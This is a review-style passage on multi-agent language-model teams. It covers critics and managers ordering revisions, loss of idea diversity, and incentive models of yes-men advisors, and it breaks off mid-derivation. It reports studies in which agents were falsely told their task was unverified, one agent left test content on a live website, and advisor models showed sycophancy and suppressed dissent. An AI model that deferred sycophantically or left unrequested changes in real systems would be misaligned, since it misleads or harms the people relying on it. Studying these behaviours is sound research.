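Some critics have even less influence. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal question-answering system in which a Critic either passes a draft or calls for a rewrite. But the orchestrator returns the first draft whenever it passes an automatic check, without reading the Critic's verdict. This happened in 98.6% of runs, so the Critic could rarely have changed the answer. *VReAct* (2026) counts a check as verification only if the controlling program enforces the verdict, because a writing model may ignore advice.

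A critic can also have the power to send work back. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a Critic scores each draft from 0 to 100 on how likely a reputable journal is to accept it. If the score is below a threshold, typically 85, the draft goes back to the model that wrote it. The Critic can't open the sources behind the draft, so it judges only the text.

### When a manager orders a revision

In the laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues, the agents share a "blackboard", a record they all read and add to. After each worker's turn, the hierarchical Manager reads the whole blackboard and follows a short guide. For example, it checks after the Researcher's turn whether the data include both specifications and customer reviews with quotes, and after the Writer's turn whether the report has the six required sections.

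If the Manager accepts the work, it calls the next worker. Otherwise it uses one of its two loop-backs, the worker produces a new version, and the Manager reads the blackboard again. The loop ends when the Critic approves the report, the Manager decides to finish, or the run reaches 15 steps.

The Writer revised its report in 31 of the 43 hierarchical runs, and the first rewrite always came after the Critic's review. In 12 runs, the Manager accepted the second draft without sending it to the Critic. In 14 others, it used its second and last loop-back to have the Critic review the rewrite, so it had none left to act on that review. Only three runs reached a third draft.

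The flat team's Critic also reviews the report, but its review is the last step. The Writer can't revise the report in response, so every flat report is a first draft.

### Results of the laptop experiment

Agachan and colleagues had each team write a report on each of 43 gaming laptops, 86 reports in total. They assigned models to roles at random and used the same assignment for both reports on a laptop, so a difference between those two reports can't come from one team having better models. Five language models then scored every report from 1 to 5. Utility is the average score for practical recommendations, root-cause analysis and strategic depth. Writing clarity is the average score for structure, coherence and conciseness.

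| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and on writing clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The effects are fairly consistent across laptops, but the scores themselves differ by less than a tenth of a point. The clearest gaps were in strategic depth (4.70 against 4.56) and conciseness (4.18 against 3.98).

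The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "possible". Giving one model authority over the others didn't make the reports more accurate, because there was almost nothing to correct. In 85 of the 86 reports, every specification from the product listing was right.

#### What changed between drafts

The gap seems to come from revising, since the hierarchical teams' first drafts, with 3.6 hedging words per 1,000, did not differ measurably from the flat reports in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. In the 31 runs with a rewrite, hedging rose from 3.5 words per 1,000 in the first draft to 5.4 in the second, and the report grew by 38 words on average.

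In the median rewrite, 88% of the words came from the previous draft in the same order. None of the 34 rewrites was a substantial reworking, and one returned the draft unchanged. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the Writer complied with the instruction to rewrite by softening its claims and adding qualifications, without reconsidering its analysis.

In the 11 runs where the Manager never used its authority, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that the authority did harm only when the Manager used it.

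### How far to trust these results

The extra hedging is small, at about two more hedging words in a thousand-word report. That can hardly make a report less useful, but it may be a sign of other changes that the word count doesn't measure.

The hedging may also have been justified. Some laptops had only five reviews, and a writer who infers a design flaw from a few complaints should probably say "may". The Critic's fact-checking tool could have encouraged this caution. It labels a claim as verified, partly verified or unverified according to how closely the claim's wording and meaning resemble stored product data and reviews. A sensible conclusion that no customer had written down would tend to get a low score, and softening it would then be reasonable. The judges' scores don't show whether the hedging was justified, because nobody measured whether the analytical claims were true.

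The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.08 and 0.17 for writing clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for utility. Much of the disagreement came from GPT-5.4 giving lower scores than the others, which matters less when each judge compares two reports on the same laptop. All five judges favoured the flat teams on utility, and that result held when any one judge was left out. For writing clarity, leaving out any one of three of the judges made the result statistically insignificant.

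Human readers didn't confirm the difference. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which, and chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 decisions. One preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19.

Writing clarity fell by 0.14 points per loop-back, but Managers chose which drafts to return and may have returned weak ones more often. The drop is also half as large without three runs in which the Manager asked for a third loop-back. Some laptops seem to lead to more cautious writing whichever team covers them. Where the hierarchical Manager had intervened, the flat team's report on the same laptop contained 3.7 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 2.0 for the other laptops.

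Comparing two drafts from the same run avoids this problem, but Agachan and colleagues compared only the drafts' wording. The judges scored finished reports, so the claim that the first drafts were better is still an inference. Having the same judges score the first drafts would test it with little extra work.

A larger gap is that the experiment can't separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising at all. The two teams formally differ in one authority link, but that link also determines whether the Writer sees criticism. A third team, whose Writer received the Critic's comments as advice and could choose whether to act on them, would show whether the order itself did any harm. The hierarchical Manager also reads the whole blackboard, while the flat one reads only the latest output. The similar first drafts suggest this mattered little.

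These findings all come from one Manager prompt and one kind of report. A reviser has much more to find and fix in a long research project or a piece of software.

### Revising only after a failed check

Based on their results, Agachan and colleagues recommend that designers make revision depend on failed checks rather than on a manager's opinion of the quality. A missing section would count as a failed check, as would a claim that the fact-checking tool can't verify. The researchers propose testing this rule in a later experiment. Their own data can't test it because the revisions they observed already followed a review by a Critic that had the fact-checking tool.

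A numerical example illustrates the reasoning behind the rule. Suppose 70 of 100 drafts are correct, and revising a draft repairs 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the correct ones. A manager who returns every draft repairs nine and spoils seven, for a net gain of two. Now suppose a check flags 80% of the wrong drafts and only 10% of the correct ones, and the manager returns only the flagged drafts. The team then revises 31 drafts instead of 100, repairing about seven and spoiling fewer than one, for a net gain of about 6.5.

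If 90 of the 100 drafts are already correct, returning all of them repairs three and spoils nine, while the same check still produces a gain of 1.5 drafts. Returning every draft therefore does more harm as the writer gets better, which may be why it did not improve the specifications in the laptop reports.

The benefit of choosing well depends on how much damage revision does. For short factual questions, *Return or Revise?* (2026) finds that always choosing correctly between draft and revision could add only as much accuracy as revision loses by overwriting correct answers. In the example with 70 correct drafts, that is seven points. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that people make few, targeted changes when they revise, while a model's revision resembles a fresh attempt at the answer. A fresh attempt can easily lose a correct answer. This isn't true of every task, since the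 laptop Writer made only light edits and its problem was closer to changing too little.

#### Evidence for the rule

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) comes close to a direct test. In its data-cleaning experiments, critics that could only write comments made the results worse than a single agent's with all six versions of the critic's prompt. The harm disappeared when the critic could run code on the data and base its comments on the output.

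The study also found that Claude, as the writing model, agreed with 95.3% of the critic's comments, while Qwen3 agreed with about 60%. Letting the critic run code was not enough to raise Claude's score above the roughly 0.82 it achieved as a single agent. The score rose to 0.87 when Claude also had to reject comments that cited no specific evidence from the data.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows a much larger contrast, but in a less realistic test. It gave models 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten requirements. When models had to find their own mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When they were told which requirements they had failed, most large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by almost 80 points to 98.4%. However, this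 feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, and few teams have a check that complete.

#### Evidence against it

Zhang and colleagues found that revision can help even when nobody has checked the work. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In one set of conditions, an agent that tried to finish was told "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete" and ordered to keep working. No verification had taken place, and every agent got the message whether or not its program worked.

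| What happened when the agent tried to finish | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| It was told to reread its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| It was told the task was not complete | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic ran the program | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over the models, and each range covers the different versions of a method. The unfounded rejection raised accuracy in every version, and its best version did almost as well as the best critic on SWE-bench Verified. The strongest results came from a version that also interrupted agents still working after 80% of their time, which left them time for repairs.

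In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that missed dates that came before the address. In one run, a critic tested a line like this and reported the failure, and the agent fixed the pattern. In another, the agent received only an unfounded rejection and found the same mistake by itself.

A coding agent can do this because it can run its program and see what happens. The laptop Writer had no tools, so when the Manager sent a report back, the Writer could do little except reword it. This suggests a weaker form of the rule, in which at least one participant must be able to check the work, though not necessarily the model that orders the revision.

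Individual results vary widely around the averages. With the same rejection message, GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. Extra checking can also spoil finished work. Kimi-K2.7-Code passed a website task when it wasn't told to recheck its work. When it was told to, it tested the site by publishing trial content, left the content there and failed the task.

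Other studies found gains from critics that had an opinion but no hard evidence. In *ProCrit* (2026), a model's revisions of its own judgements about sarcasm were substantially worse than its first drafts, but comments from a separate critic improved on those drafts. That critic had been trained on which comments lead to better revisions, so its opinions were probably better than those of a manager with only a prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model's guidance improved revised answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. The judge had no correct answer to consult, but it had specific criteria for each question, which is more than the laptop Manager had for judging strategic depth.

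The rule is therefore too strict if it forbids every revision that doesn't follow a failed check. Its warning still applies when neither the manager nor the writer can test the work and the order to revise includes no clear standard. None of these studies compared the two triggers on business reports, so the rule is untested for that kind of writing.

### What a loop costs, and when to stop it

A separate critic can cost less than making the main model check itself. In the coding experiments, the unfounded rejections raised costs by 60% to 76% on Terminal-Bench and by 48% to 56% on SWE-bench Verified, because an expensive model kept working on every task. The critics ran on a cheaper model and sent back only the work they rejected. Including the repairs, they raised costs by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified.

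Further rounds of review bring smaller gains in accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one review, 65.6% with up to two rounds, and 66.1% with up to four. Four critics who reviewed the same version separately reached 65.8% and cost 19% less in total than four rounds, because the agent received all the objections at once and revised only once.

A model can fail to fix a draft even when it is told exactly what is wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model revised until the draft was correct or it had made eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also differed in how well they revised. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3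 14B both started from drafts that Llama had written, Llama met the length requirement in 76% of cases and Qwen in 17%.

When models failed, they had often resubmitted an earlier draft, and models were much less likely to succeed after doing so. A controlling program can detect an identical draft with very little computation, so a repeat is a reasonable signal to stop or to give the task to another model.

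A check can also be so strict that nearly every draft fails it and the loop runs until the budget is gone. When *GANDR* removed the rule that let its first drafts through, only 3.6% of runs finished in the first round, and 92.7% ended without passing. A designer therefore has to decide what the system returns when no draft passes. Many loops return the latest draft, as the laptop team's did, although an earlier one may be better. Keeping every draft and running the final check on all of them would recover some of those better drafts. Where no check exists, the decision model could at least compare the first draft with the last before choosing.

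## How central authority affects the diversity of ideas

Suppose four advisors each propose a research plan and a decision model writes the final one. The team can lose variety at three points. The advisors may propose similar plans, especially if they all run on the same model. Their plans may start out different but become more alike as they talk. Or four different plans may reach the decision model, which develops one and drops the rest. Only this last loss requires final authority, although a leader who directs the discussion can also make the advisors' plans more alike.

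### When variety is worth having

When a question has one correct answer, variety among the advisors' answers is useful only because it raises the chance that one of them is correct. But for tasks such as planning research or designing a new product, many answers may be good, and the user wants the best of them.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, use product ideas to explain why variation can help. A company can discard its bad ideas, so the value of a brainstorm depends on its best idea rather than its average one. The best idea tends to improve with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. They contrast this with most management problems, where variation is a risk.

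For example, if the quality of ten independent ideas follows a normal distribution with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of the ten will average about 6.5. With a standard deviation of 2, it will average 8.1. But if the standard deviation is 1 and the ideas resemble one another, so that their quality has a correlation of 0.75, the best of the ten will average only 5.8, about the same as the best of three independent ideas.

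### The Vendi score

To measure this kind of loss, researchers need a way to count distinct ideas when most ideas overlap a little. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted one from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. The user chooses a function that rates the similarity of any two ideas, here from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The ratings for n ideas fill an n × n table, K. The score is

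VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are n numbers that add up to 1, and they describe how evenly the set spreads over separate directions. If one eigenvalue is close to 1, nearly all the ideas point the same way.

| Four ideas | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one distinct | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
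| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.9 |
| All wholly distinct | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

The score does not measure quality, so four distinct bad ideas also score 4. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality. The score also depends on what the similarity function compares. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of building software by describing it to an AI tool, applied a variant of the score to 73 websites. The result was about 12 distinct designs when comparing whole pages and about 16 when comparing only a small part of each.

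### Copies of one model start out alike

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choices even when no one is in charge of them. In one experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

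Sharing a branch name does little harm, and similar story titles may not mean the stories themselves are similar. Similar choices of project are more serious, because agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures. The agents chose the branch names and titles before a leader could have accepted or rejected any work. Anthropic attributes these similarities to the agents having the same model, similar context and similar surrounding software, and expects more variety from agents with different backgrounds.

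The same weakness appears in brainstorming. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas were about seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top 10% by customers' intention to buy, but were more alike. Data from three earlier studies of AI and creativity showed the same loss of variety. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, cites similar evidence that models' ideas fall into a few clusters, and cautions that adding agents may not fix this.

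If a centralised team produces repetitive ideas, the decision model isn't necessarily the cause. Four copies of one model that decide by vote may produce ideas that are just as repetitive.

### Research proposals from five kinds of team

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how a team's make-up affects variety. They had teams of three agents write proposals for AI research, mostly with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The agents discussed a topic for four rounds, and then one of them wrote the proposal. Each kind of team was to hold 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. The five kinds differed in the roles their prompts gave them:

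- The *baseline* team had three senior AI researchers with no separate roles.
- The *leader-led* team had an experienced leader, who assigned parts of the topic to two collaborators.
- The *horizontal* team had three first-year PhD students.
- The *interdisciplinary* team had an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher.
- The *vertical* team had a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year PhD student.

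The table gives two versions of the Vendi score. One pools the proposals on all 20 topics, and the other averages the scores for each topic. The within-topic figure for vertical teams is calculated from a difference that Chen and colleagues report. Quality and workability are scored from 1 to 10.

| Team | Vendi, all topics | Vendi, within topics | Quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
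| Leader-led | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Vertical | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Baseline | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

Chen and colleagues calculated the Vendi score by comparing the proposals' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. By that measure all proposals for AI research look fairly alike, so the students' score of 8.08 doesn't mean that they had eight ideas. If the similarity function had treated the 20 topics as wholly unrelated, a team that repeated a single proposal within each topic would have scored 20. The scores are useful for ranking teams. When five PhD students judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the Vendi score agreed with their majority 87% of the time.

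Horizontal teams came first and interdisciplinary teams last in the pooled ranking, and these positions held with two different embedding models and on two other measures of spread. The titles also fit this pattern. The students used 958 different words in 632 titles, while the interdisciplinary teams used only 729 in 924 titles, many of which combined terms such as "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological".

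The interdisciplinary teams scored 0.62 points higher on quality, a large gap given how little scores vary within each team. Chen and colleagues call it modest next to the gap in diversity, but the two scales aren't comparable. The students led by about 1.5 points on workability, or how feasible the plan is. DeepSeek-V3 assigned these scores, so it was largely grading its own work. The human annotators checked only that the proposals were coherent, relevant and plausible.

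### Whether authority causes the loss

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity. The contrast between the most and least varied teams can't establish this, because neither has a leader. The interdisciplinary prompts describe experts from the same three fields for every topic, so a proposal on robotics and one on learning theory would both include some biology and medicine. That alone could make the topics look more alike. The student prompts encourage basic questions and unconventional approaches.

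Chen and colleagues also didn't vary final authority. In all five teams, one agent wrote the proposal alone after the discussion, so the study can't show what would happen if the team instead voted on a proposal or kept several.

Comparing leader-led teams with baseline teams tests a leader's influence directly, but the results conflict. The leader-led teams were more varied in the pooled scores, yet the two looked nearly the same on a plot of each proposal's distance from its group's average, with most proposals bunched near the centre. The vertical teams were more spread out on that plot despite having a senior expert, so a hierarchy of mixed seniority seems able to keep more variety. However, their pooled score was lower than that of the leader-led teams.

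Within topics, a leader appears to narrow the range of ideas. Leader-led teams scored 2.29, compared with 3.09 for the baseline. Chen and colleagues repeated this comparison at a lower and a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), and the leader-led teams scored 18% to 26% lower at all three temperatures. This is their best evidence that authority matters, and the within-topic score is more relevant than the pooled one to a user who wants several ideas on one subject. The pooled and within-topic results could both be true if a leader makes the proposals on each topic more alike but keeps the topics further apart.

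However, another comparison in the study implies a baseline of only 1.66, which would make the leader-led teams more varied within topics as well. That figure may be a mix-up, because it almost exactly matches the score given for a different model, GPT-5.1.

Seniority by itself doesn't seem to reduce the diversity of ideas. When Chen and colleagues tested teams without a leader, teams of three senior researchers were slightly more varied within topics than teams of three junior ones (3.02 compared with 2.89). Whether the teams got firm or open-ended instructions made no significant difference.

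#### How a leader could narrow the discussion

In one session on neuroscience, the leader opened by asking one collaborator to cover applications of brain imaging and the other to cover its limits and ethics. Neither suggested another direction. The proposal, to use several kinds of brain imaging to treat disorders of memory and decision-making, combined ideas already in the discussion. By contrast, in a team of students discussing causal reasoning, one student raised the new problem of how to check causal assumptions when the true causes are unknown.

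Across 400 leader-led sessions and 400 student sessions, collaborators' messages were more similar to the leader's opening message (0.63 on average) than students' messages were to the first student's (0.44). Messages in the leader-led teams still added about as much new content to the conversation as students' messages did. This suggests that the collaborators contributed, but within the areas the leader had given them. If so, the leader's power to assign work narrows the range of ideas, rather than its power to write the final text, and a leader who assigned each collaborator a rival approach might widen that range.

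Chen and colleagues infer that junior agents "likely succumb to sycophancy". They found deferential openings such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61% of leader-led sessions and open disagreement in fewer than 1%, but they give no rates for teams without a leader. The collaborators were also prompted to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas, so many of these phrases may simply reflect the instructions.

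### More agents add little

Enlarging the team increased variety only slightly. The average within-topic score was 3.09 with three agents, 3.37 with six and 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which they treat as a loss of efficiency. Most of that fall comes from dividing by a larger number, since even an unchanged score of 3.09 would give 0.44 when divided by seven. A session produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there was little reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the size of the team.

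Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found no benefit from larger teams either. Five people rated ideas on novelty and usefulness without knowing each idea's source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score. Teams of six GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.271 and teams of three scored 0.280, a difference that could be due to chance.

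Discussion can widen the range of ideas within a session. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues followed round by round, the group's average position stabilized while the contributions spread further apart around it. The loss of diversity they describe appears between sessions, when separate teams end up with similar proposals, so a user who runs one team once wouldn't notice it.

### Letting advisors answer alone first

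Every advisor can write down an idea before reading the others', which prevents the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone. Human groups do this in the nominal group technique, in which people write alone and then discuss.

Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the agents wrote independently in the first round, talked in the next three and produced a proposal in the fifth. The leader joined only in the fourth round. These teams' ideas were more varied at first than those of teams that held a standard discussion, but the advantage did not reliably last until the final proposals.

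| Within-topic Vendi score | Independent first round | Everyone sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary | 2.53 | 2.82 |

With senior researchers, teams whose agents saw the whole conversation from the start did better on all 20 topics, but with students the difference was negligible. GPT-5.1 scored higher with independent writing than with a standard discussion, which scored 1.66. Chen and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3 shows the same ranking, but they list its scores as 3.09 for standard discussion and 2.67 for independent writing.

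Three rounds of discussion and a single author came between the first drafts and the proposal, so these results don't show that independent writing is useless. To provide a varied set of ideas, the system has to pass on those first drafts. Working alone also can't remove habits that copies of one model share, as the 18 identical branch names illustrate.

Giving copies different starting points may help more. When Anthropic searched 15 software projects for security flaws, agents working independently in assigned areas found 21, while a group of agents that could communicate and search anywhere found 266. Only 12 flaws were common to both, so each method found some that the other missed. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the group used about four times as many tokens and about half its finds were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents.

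Personas are a less certain way to create different starting points. Terwiesch and colleagues report that randomly assigned personas or design constraints made sets of product ideas more varied. Hu and colleagues found that teams with different personas were no more creative than teams with none, and that their ideas were less novel (0.480 against 0.541) but more useful. The two findings are compatible because personas can make ideas differ more from one another while making each one more conventional.

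### Using different underlying models

Models from different companies are trained differently, so they should share fewer habits. Chen and colleagues tested this with teams that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing models was the clearest success among the remedies they tried. In horizontal teams, it raised the average within-topic score from 2.75 to 3.40, with a gain on 19 of the 20 topics.

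DeepSeek-V3 was first in the team, and the prompts have the first student write the proposal, so it apparently wrote every final text while the other models advised. If so, variety among the advisors survived even though a single model made the final decision, at least when comparing different sessions.

The results are weaker for expert teams and teams with a leader. On five topics, mixing models raised the interdisciplinary score by 34% and the leader-led score by 15%, though the leader-led gain was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that using different models overcomes the influence of authority. But the mixed-model "interdisciplinary" team consisted of senior researchers instead of an AI researcher, a biologist and a doctor. Its score of 2.94 was no higher than the 3.09 for three senior researchers who all ran on DeepSeek-V3, so the change of roles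 may explain the gain. The five-topic test also showed no benefit for horizontal teams, contrary to the larger test. It used 25 sessions per topic instead of 50, and smaller sets tend to get slightly lower Vendi scores.

Other evidence supports mixing different models. Terwiesch and colleagues increased variety by pooling ideas from different vendors' models. For tasks with right answers, *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a way to choose team members for both their ability and their tendency to make different mistakes. Teams chosen this way consistently beat teams chosen for ability alone. A designer still has to check the weaker models, since a bad model can add variety by adding bad ideas.

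### Limiting who hears whom

A team can also delay agreement by limiting communication. In another design by Chen and colleagues, the program randomly divides the agents into small groups in every round, and each agent sees only what its own groups have said. A leader then writes the final answer. Based on a model's ratings of how critical each message was, these agents challenged one another more in the second half of the discussion than agents in a standard discussion or agents that first wrote independently. The variety of their ideas also recovered midway through the discussion.

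This is stronger evidence of livelier argument than of better proposals. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, subgroups seemed to reduce diversity, although the personas in that comparison also differed. Another weakness of the design for open-ended work is that the leader reads only the last few rounds, typically two, to keep its input short. An unusual idea from the first round may therefore never reach it. A program could avoid this by giving the leader a list of every proposal.

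Removing discussion can make a team less creative. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 teams that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212 for creativity, below the 0.253 of a single agent. When the team repeatedly proposed one new idea and compared it with the existing ones, the score rose to 0.308. For o3-high, a stronger reasoning model, discussion made little difference, and all scores fell between 0.322 and 0.345. Wide-ranging conversations produced more creative ideas than those that stayed on one theme. Designers should therefore choose a form of discussion that keeps producing new proposals, rather than the one with the fewest messages.

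### Keeping dissent in the final output

The final loss happens when the decision model reduces several ideas to one. The size of this loss depends on the model's judgement. If four independent ideas vary in quality as in the earlier example, the best will be about one standard deviation above average. A decision model that always recognises the best idea loses nothing by dropping the others, but one that picks at random delivers an average idea, and the user never sees the better ones. The decision model may also weaken the idea it keeps, as happened when committee chairs dropped caveats in RI-Bench and when the hierarchical laptop reports had less strategic depth.

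When a question has one correct answer, a system can examine disagreements between agents before it settles them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and checks the evidence where they diverge. It can recover a correct answer that most agents reject, but only if some agent reached that answer through clearly different reasoning. Cases where a majority overrides a correct answer may be uncommon. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 728 of about 15,600 audits of medical AI teams, or 4.7%.

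A decision model can preserve dissent only if the advisors express it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, found that teams gained more accuracy from discussion when agents were told not to hold back disagreement. Turning off the models' extended reasoning also helped, because reasoning made agents more likely to stick to the answer they had already stated and less likely to reconsider a minority view.

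An agent that changes its answer under pressure may still hold useful information. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that adopted a majority's answer still represented the premise of their original answer in their internal activity, though this doesn't prove that they believed it. The trace was much weaker when a coordinator ordered every agent to state a particular answer. The paper's measure of it fell from between 0.48 and 0.79 before any pressure to 0.25 in one model and at most 0.04 in the other three. A decision model reads only the advisors' text, so it would miss the dissent in both situations. The controlling program can prevent this by saving each advisor's first answer before any discussion or order and giving it to the decision model with the later advice.

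For open-ended work, the simplest change is to let the decision model return a shortlist, with its preferred plan first and a reason for ranking each alternative lower. Chen and colleagues did not test this because their format allowed one proposal per session. Running the team again is a poor substitute if it keeps producing similar plans, as theirs often did over 50 sessions on a topic. Generating many more ideas can still help when they take little effort to produce. Terwiesch and colleagues found that going from 100 AI-generated ideas to 1,000 kept widening the range, almost to the level of human ideas, but someone then has to sort through them all.

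## How incentives and training can slant advice

A decision model can choose well among proposals only if its advisors accurately report what they found. Advisors are likely to slant their work when they can predict what the decision model will choose, they are rewarded for agreeing with it or for having their advice adopted, and it can't easily check what they write. The problem shrinks if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, LLM Council's advisors can't predict what the Chairman will choose because they aren't told there is one, and a coding agent can run its program to check whether a critic's complaint is true.

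A language model is rewarded during training, not for the answers it gives once finished. Those rewards make some kinds of response more likely than others, and the habits persist when the model is used. Economists studied the same problem in employees long before language models existed.

### Employees who repeat the boss's opinion

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and an employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's report only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate. That gives the employee a reason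 to work, but also a reason to report whatever the boss already believes. This pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to make the employee work, so it can arise even if the boss isn't vain.

Rewarding an advisor for agreeing with the decision model can make the final decision less accurate. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, an advisor's finding is right 80% of the time, the decision model's opinion before any advice is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. An advisor rewarded for correctness reports its own finding even if it knows that the decision model disagrees, because the advisor is right in 73% of their disagreements. If the decision model follows this advice, it is right 80% of the time. An advisor that is rewarded for agreement and knows the decision model's opinion repeats it, so the decision model is right 60% of the time,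 the same as without an advisor.

The decision model may also become too confident. When an honest advisor independently agrees with the prior view, that view is right 86% of the time. If the model mistakes a yes-man for an honest advisor, it will therefore be 86% confident in a view that still has a 60% chance of being right.

When the prior view is hidden, even an advisor rewarded for agreement does best by reporting what it found, because its finding matches the prior view 56% of the time and the opposite answer matches it 44% of the time. This is why the boss in Prendergast's model can base rewards on closeness. The incentive to work is weak, though, since a guess would match half the time. And if the advisor gets a hint about the prior view that is right more than 56% of the time and has no other connection with its finding, it gets more reward by repeating the hint. A slightly leading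 question from the decision model could provide such a hint.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to forgo incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that conformity probably leads firms to centralise more decisions. Teams of models could also become more centralised. A designer who sees that the advisors never add anything might let the decision model decide alone, although the advisors may only have been copying it.

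Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms can get both effort and truthful reports from a worker by using what they call integrity contracts. The yes-man problem therefore results from how the firm pays for advice, and a better payment rule can remove it, at least in theory.

### What a biased advisor can credibly say

An advisor may also have a goal of its own. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Their main result is that the sender gives vague advice, dividing the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, reporting only which range the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

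In the standard example, the fact that matters, called the state, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the advisor knows the state. The decision-maker wants an action equal to the state, while the advisor wants one 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their target. Giving advice carries no penalty, nobody can verify the advice, and the decision-maker knows about the advisor's bias.

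The advisor won't stay exactly honest under these conditions. If the decision-maker believed every number, the advisor would report 0.5 when the state was 0.4. If the decision-maker then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the advisor would report 0.6 instead.

A rougher kind of advice can last. Let the advisor say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. On hearing "low", the decision-maker knows that the state is somewhere between 0 and t, so the best action is the midpoint, t/2. On hearing "high", the best action is (1 + t)/2. For the advisor to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the state is exactly t. Its target there is t + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the two actions:

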